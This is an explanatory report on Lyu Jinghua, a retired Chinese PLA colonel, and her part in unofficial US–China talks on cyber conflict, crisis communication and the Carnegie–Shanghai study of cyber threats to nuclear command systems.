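# Lyu Jinghua and unofficial US–China dialogue on cyber security and military AI

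## Who is Lyu Jinghua, and which US–China exchanges did she take part in?

Lyu Jinghua (吕晶华) is a retired colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a researcher on cyber security and US–China military relations. She spent her last ten years in the PLA studying the United States. Since leaving in 2016, she has worked for Chinese and American think tanks and for a Geneva organisation that mediates conflicts. In these posts she joined unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, mostly on how to keep a cyber operation from turning into a war, and wrote on the same subject for readers in both countries.

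### Official talks, unofficial talks and confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify meetings between states by who attends. In Track I talks, officials meet on official business. In May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a Track I dialogue on AI. The 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the dialogue was likely to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety.

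Track II talks are between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day Track II meeting in Beijing, where former officials, academics and people from industry talked off the record about semiconductors and other matters. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, uses "Track 1.5" for a hybrid in which serving officials join the experts in a private capacity.

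A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another's actions, without limiting either state's weapons. In November 2014, for example, the US Defense Department and China's Ministry of National Defense signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Each side may brief the other on changes in its defence policy and invite the other to observe exercises. *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (Levite and Lyu, 2019) describes all of these steps as voluntary.

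Militaries that distrust each other need such measures but struggle to negotiate them, because official contact tends to stop when relations worsen. In April 2008, for example, the US and Chinese defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon and agreed to meet again. Later that year the Pentagon decided to sell arms to Taiwan, military exchanges stopped, and the second session never took place. Unofficial meetings on nuclear issues, which had begun in 2004, continued until 2019, and Roberts writes that they were "essentially the only game in town" over those fifteen years. There were 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Beijing series grew from 29 participants to more than 80, including PLA officers and retired American four-star commanders.

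Unofficial talks also let people raise subjects that their governments are not ready to discuss. Lyu was one of twelve contributors, six American and six Chinese, to *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*. Kim (2021) reports in that volume that all twelve saw value in using nongovernmental experts to raise such subjects.

Secrecy is another obstacle, and it is severe for cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Officials who know the classified facts cannot share them with a rival, and often cannot share them with colleagues in other departments. Thomas Carothers, then interim president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made this point in his foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), by Levite, Lyu and colleagues, a study that Carnegie wrote with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.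 Outside experts working from public sources can give both governments a common text to debate. They could also fill a gap in official dialogue on cyber issues. At the start of 2019, several official US–China channels covered cybercrime and network emergencies, but Lyu (2019), in *Keeping China–U.S. Cyber Conflict Off the Cards*, noted that none of them involved the militaries.

The US Defense Department spent about $5 million on the nuclear meetings and withdrew its support in 2019, after Chinese participation declined and Americans grew frustrated that China would not agree to official talks. When veterans of the meetings reviewed them online in 2020, the Chinese participants said the American hope for official talks had hindered an unofficial channel that was useful to both countries. They particularly valued having experts at home who could explain shifts in American policy to China's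 leaders, and Lyu did similar work in the PLA.

### From the PLA to Washington and Geneva

Lyu was born in Hebei province and was 43 when she gave an interview to The Wire China, an online magazine, in November 2020. She had served in the PLA for more than twenty years. Her last post was at the Center on China-America Defense Relations of the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institution in Beijing. Major General Yao Yunzhu directed a centre at the academy with almost the same English name, very likely the same one. Yao took part in the unofficial nuclear talks and wrote the Chinese history of them for Roberts's volume.

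Lyu described her work as trying to help people in China, especially in the military, understand what the United States was doing and why it had adopted its policies.

During these years she was also an official delegate at defence forums. The Wire China lists three that she attended for the PLA: the Xiangshan Forum in China, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore and the Seoul Defense Dialogue. It is common in China for researchers to represent the army. *Chinese military delegation attends Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the defence ministry sent a delegation of "experts and scholars" to the 2026 dialogue, led by a professor from the National Defense University and including members from the Academy of Military Science. Scholars on such a delegation are part of an official party. Lyu's forum appearances therefore differ from everything she did after 2016, when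 she no longer represented the PLA.

After retiring in 2016, she spent over a year at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese public policy think tank, and in 2018 joined Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative as a visiting scholar. In Beijing she had given Chinese readers an account of the United States that they did not often hear. She told The Wire China that in Washington she was instead "giving the Western audience a voice from China".

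At first, Lyu recalled, some people "saw me just as a retired military officer" and distrusted her, but their impression changed once they got to know her. She found most of her academic exchanges worthwhile, including those that ended in disagreement, because some disagreements came from misunderstanding and others from real differences of national interest. She worried about the argument that a country under Communist Party rule could never be a peaceful counterpart, because that argument left nothing to negotiate. Likewise, she told her peers in China to stop using the word "American" to explain policy, as if the United States had a single view of China.

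Lyu left the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace around the start of 2021. The exact date is uncertain because, in April 2021, Kim described her as a former visiting scholar while Levite and colleagues described her as a current one. That year she joined the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a mediation organisation in Geneva. As of April 2024, HD's profile of her also listed her as a guest researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. It is unclear whether she still holds these two positions, and no later post has been found. The outline of her earlier career is more certain, since HD's profile agrees with Carnegie's profile, *Lyu Jinghua*, and with a short biography on the legal and security site Lawfare, also titled *Lyu Jinghua*. However, all three probably rely on information she supplied.

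### Explaining each country to the other

There is more evidence of Lyu's role as interpreter than of her other two roles, because it produced articles. In January 2019, Lyu and Ariel Levite, a Carnegie colleague and former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, published an article in *China Military Science*, the journal of the academy where Lyu had worked. In March they published another in the Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet.

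The January article gives a good example of such interpreting. When the United States repealed its net neutrality rule, which had governed how internet providers treat traffic, Americans on both sides of the dispute saw it as a purely domestic matter. In China, a rumour spread that the repeal would authorise the US government to launch cyber attacks on China and cut its access to the internet. Americans mostly read the early drafts of China's Cybersecurity Law as a way to make foreign companies hand over source code and intellectual property. Levite and Lyu use the two cases to show how readily each country suspects the other. The parallel is a little uneven, because they write that China appears to have misread the American repeal but do not say that Americans misread the Chinese law.

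*Is There Common Ground in U.S.-China Cyber Rivalry?* (Lyu and Levite, 2019), written for an American audience, described each side's grievances. Americans objected to the theft of trade secrets and the penetration of critical infrastructure, and they feared back doors in Chinese equipment. The first Chinese concern was dependence on American technology. Chinese networks ran on Cisco, IBM, Intel and Oracle products, and Chinese scholars remembered Microsoft's decision to end support for Windows XP in 2014 and Washington's ban, later reversed, on selling components to the telecommunications company ZTE. American warnings about Huawei, another Chinese telecommunications company, struck Chinese readers as hypocritical after leaks by the US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden led to reports that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks. Lyu and Levite wrote that they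 could not gauge whose fears were justified, but that both sides plainly believed the threats were real.

Lyu sometimes argued for the Chinese government's position as well as explaining it. When The Wire China asked her what Americans most misunderstood about the PLA, she gave the government's view that it is a defensive army, which Americans mistook for an aggressive one. She cited China's fourteen land neighbours, the army's enormous task in defending the borders and the damage that a war would do to China's economy. In the same interview, though, she called two other views "both wrong": the conclusion she attributed to American elites, that engagement with China had failed, and the one she attributed to Chinese elites, that the international system would never accept China.

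She also wrote for Chinese readers without a co-author. Carnegie credits her with extensive work on cyber conflict in *China Military Science*, *International Review*, *Military Art Journal* and the *PLA Daily*, but little of it is easy to find on the open web. The only Chinese-language text easily found under her Chinese name, 吕晶华, is the Chinese edition of the study with the Shanghai institutes, *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (2021), by Levite, Lyu and colleagues. Outsiders can therefore learn her views mostly from what she wrote for or with foreigners after leaving the army.

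### The documented exchanges

Her articles show what she thought. Evidence of the meetings she attended is much scarcer.

| Exchange | Lyu's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangshan, Shangri-La and Seoul forums, by 2016 | Official PLA delegate | Weak: one sentence in The Wire China, with no years and no account of what she said |
| Carnegie–Shanghai study, 2017–2021 | Member of Carnegie's team and co-author | Strong: Levite and colleagues name her, the other participants and the dates of the main meetings |
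| US Institute of Peace workshops, winter 2020 | One of six Chinese experts | Strong: Kim names her and prints her signed essay on cyberspace |
| Academic exchanges in Washington, from 2018 | Participant | Weak: her own general remark to The Wire China, with no names or dates |

The three forums bring many countries together, so attending them did not necessarily mean talking to Americans. Solid evidence exists for only two US–China exchanges, and it has gaps in both cases.

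The Carnegie–Shanghai study dealt with cyber threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Its first working meetings took place in 2017, before Lyu came to Carnegie, so she cannot have been on its team from the start. Levite and colleagues do not record who attended which session or who drafted which passage. Unusually, Lyu, a retired Chinese colonel, was on the American institution's team, opposite Chinese scholars. Her two co-authors on the Carnegie side were an American and a former Israeli official, so the teams were not national delegations.

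The US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, asked one Chinese and one American expert to write parallel essays on each subject. Lyu wrote on cyberspace opposite Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations. She signed her essay alone, so it is the best evidence of what she herself contributed to an unofficial exchange. It is harder to tell who said what in the workshops, because Kim summarises the recurring points without attributing them to anyone and warns that not every author endorsed them all.

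Institutions Lyu has been affiliated with took part in other exchanges, but she is not named as a participant. Officers from the Academy of Military Science attended the Beijing nuclear dialogue during her years there, so she may have gone too, but no public list includes her, and she was not among the participants in the 2020 review. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes a US–China Track II dialogue on AI and national security that CISS has run with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Lyu's only known link to it is her later affiliation with CISS. HD and CISS also held four rounds of talks on AI in 2024 and 2025, but these were with European experts, and the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) lists no participants.

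Gaps like these follow from the rules of such meetings. According to Yao's account in Roberts's volume, participants in the nuclear talks attended in a private capacity, the press was kept out, and the two sides agreed on a brief news release. The American organisers then published short summaries. Some organisers disclose more, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations printed the names of both delegations after its 2025 meeting. But people have reasons to prefer silence. At the 2020 review, both sides spoke of the professional and sometimes personal risks of joining a cooperative activity, even an unofficial one, while relations were getting worse.

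Levite and Lyu wrote in 2019 that Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on cyber matters "abound". They gave the Guanchao Forum as an example but did not say whether either of them had attended. Lyu may well have taken part in undocumented meetings, particularly since 2021, when she joined HD, whose business is discreet talks. Her HD profile lists her research subjects but none of the dialogues she has worked on.

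## What did she say dialogue can achieve, which measures did she propose, and what limits did she see?

In the articles she wrote alone, Lyu said that dialogue could stop a cyber incident from growing into a war, but she did not expect it to end the rivalry between China and the United States. Most of her proposals would extend to cyberspace the arrangements that the two militaries already had for their other forces.

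### Why cyber incidents could escalate

Lyu set out her reasoning most clearly in January 2019. She argued that cyber operations escalate easily because an intruder's intentions are hard to judge and an operation's effects are hard to predict. If the two countries fought, she expected cyberspace to be one of the first and most destabilising areas of conflict. Since the existing US–China cyber channels left out the armed forces, she concluded that the two defence ministries should extend their own channels to cover cyberspace.

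She had given examples of both problems a few weeks earlier, in *What Really Matters in 'Defending Forward'?* (2018). If the US military entered a network in another country to stop a private hacker, the host government, having had no warning, might mistake the intrusion for an attack on itself and hit back. For unforeseen effects she pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. In 2017, years after the worm's release, the security company Kaspersky found that one of the Windows flaws it had used was still the most widely exploited software bug in the world. This example fits loosely, because it shows other people exploiting the same flaw, not the worm itself having unforeseen effects.

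*A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy* (Lyu, 2018) compares the Pentagon's cyber strategy of September 2018 with those of 2011 and 2015. The new strategy announced a policy of "defending forward", which meant disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when it fell short of armed conflict. Phrases such as "control conflict escalation" had disappeared, and China now came first in the list of hostile states. Lyu feared a security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its rivals do the same and all of them end up less safe. She proposed that the United States restrain itself first. Others might then do likewise, and non-binding agreements and eventually treaties could follow. Her model was the understanding that Presidents Xi and Obama reached in 2015, after which commercial cyber espionage from China reportedly fell, "at least in the first few months".

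Robert Chesney, an American law professor and co-founder of Lawfare, answered her within days in *An American Perspective on a Chinese Perspective* (Chesney, 2018). He agreed that defending forward could make escalation more likely. But he found her account of its origins "deeply unconvincing", because she had passed over the Russian, Iranian and North Korean operations that prompted it and said almost nothing about China's theft of American intellectual property. He argued that the Pentagon had not started the escalation, since many states were already operating in each other's networks. He doubted that the 2015 understanding had really restrained China. He also could not see what "self-restraint" would require. The norms Lyu cited mostly protected targets such as banks and nuclear plants, while defending forward was aimed at the hackers' own networks.

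Lyu's reply in November 2018 answered some of this. She listed the attacks Chesney had mentioned alongside Stuxnet and suspected operations by the US National Security Agency, and wrote that she did not consider any country "completely innocent". She also replaced the general call for restraint with specific questions about which attacks would trigger an American response, whether Washington would warn a government before acting against a private hacker on its territory, and whether cyber weapons could carry code that marked them as tools for spying or for attack. She was less persuasive when she argued that the United States was already comparatively safe. She cited figures from the company Panda Security, according to which attackers hit 0.99 per cent of American machines in 2017 and 3.42 per cent of Chinese ones. These figures cover attacks of every kind, so they are weak evidence about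 the state campaigns that worried Chesney.

Her premise that cyber operations escalate easily is also open to doubt. She cited "Left of Launch", the American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch, as an example of an escalatory measure. But the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the operations against North Korea's weapons programme failed to stop it but demonstrated American capability and avoided escalation. Lyu's own example counts against her, though a single case cannot settle the matter, particularly since China could retaliate in many more ways than North Korea.

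### Extending military channels to cyberspace

Lyu's simplest proposal in January 2019 was to use the telephone link between the two defence ministries in a cyber crisis, as the navies had once used it to discuss tensions in the South China Sea. If the Pentagon found foreign code in a military network, for example, it could ask Beijing about it before deciding whether to retaliate. Lyu did not say who should place such a call or how much they should disclose. Disclosure is harder for cyber operations than for naval ones, because both navies can see a ship, whereas a government cannot explain a secret intrusion without admitting to it.

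Lyu also wanted the briefings and invitations to exercises under the 2014 memorandum on major military activities to cover cyber forces, and each side to explain its cyber doctrine. Her reading of the Pentagon's 2018 strategy shows why this might help. Working only from a published summary, she took the order in which it listed four hostile states as a signal to Beijing. An American briefer could have told Chinese officers whether the order meant anything. China would have had more to disclose because, as Lyu acknowledged, it had published no detailed official account of how its strategy of "active defence" would work in cyberspace.

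The rules she suggested were more ambitious, and she offered them only as subjects for discussion:

- **Cross-domain operations.** A ban would cover escalatory uses of code against physical weapons or facilities, such as Stuxnet and Left of Launch.
- **Forbidden targets.** Neither side would attack critical infrastructure. A group of government experts at the United Nations had already recommended this.
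- **Damage control.** Cyber weapons might, for example, have to destroy themselves after use, so that nobody else could pick them up.

The ban on cross-domain operations would have constrained Washington more than Beijing, since both of her examples are operations widely attributed to the United States. The ban on attacking infrastructure would constrain China as well. Responsible Statecraft's *Risks are higher than ever for US- China cyber war* describes warnings from senior American officials that Chinese hackers are shifting towards critical infrastructure. Even an agreed ban might leave much of that problem unsolved, because hackers can break into a power grid and wait to attack. Unless the ban also covered such preparations, each side would still have reason to fear the other.

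China and the United States had already agreed on some general principles for managing crises. They would send clear signals, respond proportionately and avoid commitment traps, in which leaders make threats they cannot back away from. Lyu wanted the two sides to work out what these principles mean in cyberspace. Clear signalling, for example, is harder there. A government can show resolve by moving a fleet, but a secret cyber operation sends no signal until somebody finds it, and the finder may misread it.

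Lyu proposed that think tanks begin this work with tabletop exercises. Participants talk through an invented crisis, decide at each stage what their side would do and see how the other side responds. She also wanted security dialogues at every level to discuss cyber crises, and the exercises would have given officials a starting point.

### Her priorities in 2020

By 2020 Lyu was writing about the military relationship as a whole. In May, she warned in *U.S., China Should Pursue Peace, Not Military Brinkmanship* (Lyu, 2020) that the COVID-19 pandemic was making an accident at sea or in the air more likely. Both militaries had cancelled exercises and quarantined troops, which reduced their readiness, while their ships were confronting each other in the South China Sea and leaders in both countries were airing conspiracy theories about the virus. She called for a better hotline, agreed crisis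 principles and clearer red lines. She also suggested that the two militaries help South and Southeast Asian countries fight the disease, and conceded that some readers might find her suggestions far-fetched.

In her November interview with The Wire China, Lyu named three priorities. The first was hotlines that worked around the clock and "during a crisis". The second was for the militaries to resume their dialogues, most of which were no longer taking place as planned. The third was to keep space for Track II talks, where think tanks could discuss in depth what the principles of crisis management should be, which scenarios and risks were most dangerous, and how to keep a crisis from escalating.

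This is the fullest case for Track II that she made on her own, but it is narrow. She valued unofficial talks as preparation for a crisis, during which the two militaries would still have to speak to each other directly.

Other Chinese scholars had similar priorities. In an essay translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the security scholar Zhang Tuosheng called crisis management the "primary and strategic task" in US–China security relations.

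### The limits she named

Lyu told The Wire China that she worried most about arguments based on ideology, because negotiators can exchange concessions on hotlines or exercises but not on Communist Party rule.

Another limit was that the two governments shared concerns but had different priorities. Both considered information security important, but she said that for the United States this chiefly meant protecting personal data, while for China it meant keeping the flow of information from endangering social stability. Both also wanted to secure critical infrastructure, but Americans thought first of defending it against attack, while Chinese officials thought first of making it self-reliant. In *What Are China’s Cyber Capabilities and Intentions?* (2019), Lyu traced China's concern about stability to protesters' use of social media in Iran in 2009, in the Arab Spring and in London in 2011.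 She attributed its aim of self-reliance to its dependence on American technology.

These differences affect some of her proposals more than others. A rule on "information security" would require one side to guard its databases but allow the other to control what its citizens read, so the two governments could sign it and still disagree about what it meant. She admitted that they could not yet find enough common ground to set rules. A hotline needs much less agreement, because each side can use it without accepting the other's view of what is worth protecting.

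The third limit she saw was volatile policy. Under the first Trump administration, she said, the two sides could reach agreement one day and find it "off again" the next. She expected Joe Biden's policy to be harsher on China in some ways but more predictable, and thought this would make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

### How the military channels have fared since 2020

In the same interview, Lyu said that the two militaries were "collaborating very well" despite many frustrations. Both recognised that a misunderstanding could lead to war, which gave them a reason to work together even as overall relations worsened. Her description was generous, given that six months earlier she had warned that two nuclear powers might stumble into a war, and she was now asking the militaries to resume lapsed dialogues. Some recent evidence did support her. Zhang (2020), in *China, US militaries to enhance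 dialogue, manage differences*, reports that officials from both militaries held a video conference on risk management on 28 and 29 October 2020.

This collaboration ended with the next dispute over Taiwan. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart, and a 24-hour hotline is of little use if one side refuses calls in this way.

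Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The defence chiefs were speaking again by April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In November 2024 China's defence minister declined a meeting, which Robertson described as the first breakdown in a year (2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

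The channels had improved by late 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

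The working group is supposed to meet every year, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) counts the November session as only the fourth. If the series began with the video conference of October 2020, which the Pentagon called the group's first meeting, the group has missed several years. The memorandum was still being negotiated in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the US administration. None of these accounts of the 2026 military talks mentions cyber operations, so the gap Lyu described in 2019 may remain.

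Lyu was right about the motive, as both militaries have kept returning to crisis management, but she was too optimistic about how well it would hold. China has broken off contact during the disputes in which contact would have been most useful, and she did not list this among the limits of dialogue. She came close when she told The Wire China that the Taiwan Strait was the riskiest area and that China would have to react if it felt that peaceful reunification was in danger. China's reaction in 2022 included cancelling military talks.

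Her point about volatility also needs adjusting. The longest interruption came under Biden, whom she had expected to be more predictable, and the progress of 2026 came under Donald Trump. A steady policy in Washington is evidently not enough to protect the talks. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But the progress may not last. Two months later, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still called the détente fragile, citing new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal.

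### Do Chinese participants only repeat the official line?

Critics of Track II talks with China say the Chinese participants only repeat their government's positions. If so, Americans could learn as much from the government's published white papers.

Some of Lyu's writing supports the objection. Her April 2019 article argued that China's aims in cyberspace were defensive, and it relied heavily on Chinese defence white papers and a study by the academy where she had worked. She wrote that there was no "irrefutable evidence" of China's involvement in destructive cyber attacks. She noted the accusations that China stole trade secrets and the reported decline in such theft after 2015, but did not say whether the accusations were true. She cited China's rank of 80th among 176 countries on an information technology index to argue that fears of Chinese cyber power were exaggerated. That index measures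 a population's access to the technology and use of it, which is a poor guide to what a military can do.

Lyu's reading of American strategy does not seem to have changed much after she retired. Defense One's *Here's a Chinese Take on the Pentagon's New Cyber Strategy* (2015) describes a critique by "Lu Jinghua" of the Academy of Military Science, who is very probably the same person. She summed up that year's Pentagon strategy as deterrence, offence and alliances. Three years later, as a visiting scholar in Washington, she again stressed the move towards offence.

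Institutional ties also support the objection. The PLA's National Defence University helped found the Shanghai research centre that worked with Carnegie on their joint study. Levite and colleagues describe the centre as serving China's highest decision-making bodies in internet policy and diplomacy.

However, Lyu did not always follow the line of her former colleagues. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* quotes Major General Ye Zheng, who also worked at the academy, describing the making of cyber rules as a "strategic game and security struggle". Lyu wrote that both countries would gain from these rules. The contrast is limited, since China's 2015 defence white paper also endorsed international cyber cooperation. Her reply to Chesney is better evidence, because when an American challenged her in public, she acknowledged that no country was innocent and made her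 proposals more specific.

A participant who never departs from the official line can still be useful if the purpose is to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding. Americans planning a cyber operation or publishing a strategy need to know how the Chinese military would read it. Someone who spent years in that military can tell them, and may also report the American response to Beijing. A more detached scholar might speak more freely but would know less about how officers think. Such dialogue does not help Americans judge whether China's account of its own conduct is true. For that they need other evidence, such as the record of intrusions that Chesney cited against Lyu's first article.

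## What did the Carnegie–Shanghai study propose, and where did the two sides disagree?

The Carnegie–Shanghai study dealt with a narrower danger than Lyu's own articles did. The two teams agreed on how a cyber operation against nuclear command systems could lead to nuclear war by mistake, and they listed steps to prevent it. They disagreed about several of those steps and published their disagreements.

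### How the teams worked

Before starting, the experts made sure that both governments would welcome the project, though neither promised to endorse the results. Working groups met in Washington in March 2017 and in Beijing in June 2017, October 2018 and November 2019. The teams also held seminars in Shanghai in January 2018 and in Beijing in March 2019, and more than ten others online.

Carnegie's team had six members, including Lyu. The Chinese team had four, including Lu Chuanying, who directs the Shanghai institutes' research centre on cyberspace. Both teams consulted specialists, including a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, professors from the PLA's National Defence University, and researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The teams worked from public sources and went through the English and Chinese texts together word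 by word. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for Carnegie's part, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported the Shanghai institutes.

The PDF by Levite and colleagues lists Lyu second of seven authors and Carnegie's web page lists her third, so the order of names doesn't show how much she contributed to the joint text. The proposal to use existing military channels resembles what she wrote in 2019, but a colleague could equally have suggested it.

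### Why spying can look like preparation for attack

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons and carry their orders to the forces. Levite and colleagues include supporting equipment that these systems depend on, such as power supplies. NC3 has to deliver genuine orders even under attack and prevent unauthorized people from issuing them. An intruder who cut a link, altered data or copied secrets might make a government doubt that its weapons would work when needed.

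Nuclear states have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3, since doing so can warn them that a rival is preparing to launch or reassure them that it is not. But an intruder needs much the same access to copy data as to corrupt it. As one veteran cyber operator put it, "when you are in, you are in". Someone who finds the intruder's code therefore cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage.

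Dual-use systems, which serve both conventional and nuclear forces, make this worse. China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles. The United States is linking the sensors and communications of all its armed services in a network that its officials expect to be "intertwined" with NC3. Because governments keep the layout of NC3 secret, a state that wanted only to win a conventional battle might attack such a system without knowing its nuclear role.

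Attribution, or working out who carried out an operation, is also difficult. Russian hackers once took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false signs of North Korean origin in their malware. Investigators eventually traced both operations to Russia, but a government in a nuclear crisis might have to decide within hours.

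The teams singled out four types of scenario:

- One state spies inside the core of the other's NC3.
- It spies in a dual-use or supporting system, perhaps without knowing that nuclear forces depend on it.
- It attacks a dual-use or supporting system for a conventional purpose, with no intention of affecting nuclear weapons.
- A government that already fears hackers mistakes a malfunction or a human error for an attack and overreacts.

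The worst consequence would be nuclear war, which could start if a state fired its weapons because it expected to lose the ability to fire them. A weapon might also be used by accident or without authorization, for example if broken communications stopped commanders from withdrawing permission to fire. Short of nuclear use, a misread intrusion could escalate a crisis. In the longer term, a state that no longer trusted its NC3 might build more weapons or loosen its controls on them.

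### An example: foreign code in a radar

In a hypothetical confrontation between Chinese and American forces near Taiwan, Chinese technicians find foreign code in the computers of a long-range radar. The radar tracks approaching ships and aircraft, but it also feeds China's missile warning system. Levite and colleagues believe that some real Chinese radars may serve both purposes.

American operators may have planted the code to learn what Chinese commanders could see, or to blind the radar and protect US ships if fighting began. They may not have known that the radar had a nuclear role. The technicians can see only that somebody is reading the radar's data and might be able to change it. Their superiors know that Washington has never accepted mutual vulnerability with China as the basis of the relationship, and that it has used cyber operations against North Korean missiles. They might conclude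 that the United States was preparing to destroy China's nuclear forces, and they might also be wrong about who planted the code.

Every response has a drawback. If the technicians quietly removed the code, the Americans would lose their view of the radar and might take this as a sign that China was about to attack. If Beijing called the Pentagon, it would reveal what it had found and might not believe the answer. Dispersing missiles or fitting them with warheads would protect them from a first strike, but American satellites might detect this. US commanders would then have more reason to strike early, to limit the damage China could do. China could also break into American warning systems to find out what was happening, but Washington would then face the same problem.

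### The measures

The teams' first proposal needed no agreement between the governments. Each would review its own cyber operations at five levels:

- **Policy.** Political leaders would consider how people at home and abroad would react if they discovered the operation.
- **Technical.** Specialists would assess whether the code would work as intended, and whether others could capture it and use it against its makers.
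- **Operational.** An authorised chain of command would keep control throughout.
- **Intelligence.** Officials would weigh what they stood to learn against the sources and methods they would lose if the rival found out.
- **Legal.** Lawyers would check both the tool and its planned use.

In the radar case, a reviewer who knew about the nuclear connection could have stopped the operation. But cyber and nuclear specialists work in separate, secretive communities, so the review would help only if somebody had access to both. *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2021), which two of Lyu's American-side colleagues wrote without her, adds that independent "red teams" should assess sensitive operations, because the people who propose an operation should not also judge it.

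The teams also wanted each country to protect its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without alarming the other. Backup power and fewer internet connections would help a state survive an attack without helping it launch one. China could promise not to mount warheads on missiles, not to give local commanders authority to launch, and not to fire on warning of an attack.

A more ambitious proposal was a pledge not to enter the other side's core NC3 by cyber means. It could take three forms, starting with the most demanding:

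1. The governments would agree on a general description of core components, such as command posts and warning satellites, and place them all off limits.
2. Each would give the other a list of systems to avoid. It could keep some systems off the list, but the other side would not break the pledge by entering those inadvertently.
3. Neither would share a list. A government that found an intruder in a system it considered core would notify the other, which would have to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.

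The governments could also limit any of these pledges to peacetime. The notification version requires the least disclosure, but it applies only after someone has found an intruder and become suspicious. Even so, Beijing would have an agreed way to bring up the code in the radar and a specific response to ask for.

Under another proposal, only a leader with the authority to order nuclear use could approve a deliberate attack on nuclear weapons or NC3 during a conflict. Leaders would also be responsible for such attacks by their cyber operators, even those they had not expressly approved. This would address American fears that Chinese operators act with little supervision from their leaders. The proposal might not cover the radar operation, because the Americans who planned it would not have considered the radar part of NC3.

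The two countries could also agree not to attack the satellites on which nuclear forces depend. The ban could cover every kind of attack or only some. For example, it could forbid spoofing, which feeds a system false signals, but allow jamming, which blocks real ones. Neither side would have to reveal where its NC3 began and ended. The Chinese analyst Tianjiao Jiang (2026), who cites the joint study, fears that the American satellite network Starlink could carry lasers or jammers. Jiang argues that a state might use them for "probing attacks" in a crisis because their effects are reversible and hard to attribute.

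To deal with third parties, each government would restrain hackers who worked under its direction, operated from its territory or used tools it had developed. It would also restrain allies over whom it had considerable influence.

Finally, the teams matched these subjects to existing forums. Senior officials could discuss policy changes in the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, and mid-level officers could discuss cyber forces in the Joint Staff Dialogue. The two countries' computer emergency response teams could exchange technical warnings, and the defence ministries could use their hotline in a crisis. However, the Joint Staff Dialogue had been suspended since 2018, and the Carnegie and Shanghai teams wrote that the two countries were having no meaningful discussions on cyber security.

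### Where the two sides disagreed

The Chinese participants generally welcomed the pledge to stay out of core NC3. They thought the United States was able and willing to penetrate China's command systems, and doubted that China could penetrate American ones as effectively. The American experts found the pledge "either inadvisable or impractical". They assumed that China would start any conflict, wanted to keep the means of disrupting Chinese missiles, and doubted that China would honour the pledge. They preferred each government to study the risks in secret and run its own exercises.

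The positions were reversed on third parties. The Americans stressed that both countries had an interest in controlling hackers and said Chinese action would help build trust, while the Chinese doubted that such commitments were feasible in the political climate of the time. Each side seems to have favored the commitments that would restrict the other more.

They also disagreed about where to begin. American officials wanted to settle concrete problems and build trust along the way. Chinese officials wanted trust first, and without it they regarded requests for information about their capabilities as another form of spying. This view grew stronger when a cyber security working group set up in 2013 collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese officers. The Americans took China's refusal to discuss its offensive capabilities as a sign of bad faith.

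This disagreement matters most because it can prevent talks on all the others. It has also lasted. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials still want to stabilise political relations before taking up nuclear issues. To get around the disagreement, the teams proposed that each country start with internal reviews and exercises, which require no trust, and then move cautiously to talks. All the participants wanted a dialogue on cyber risks to NC3, although some Chinese participants worried that the stronger side would gain more from it.

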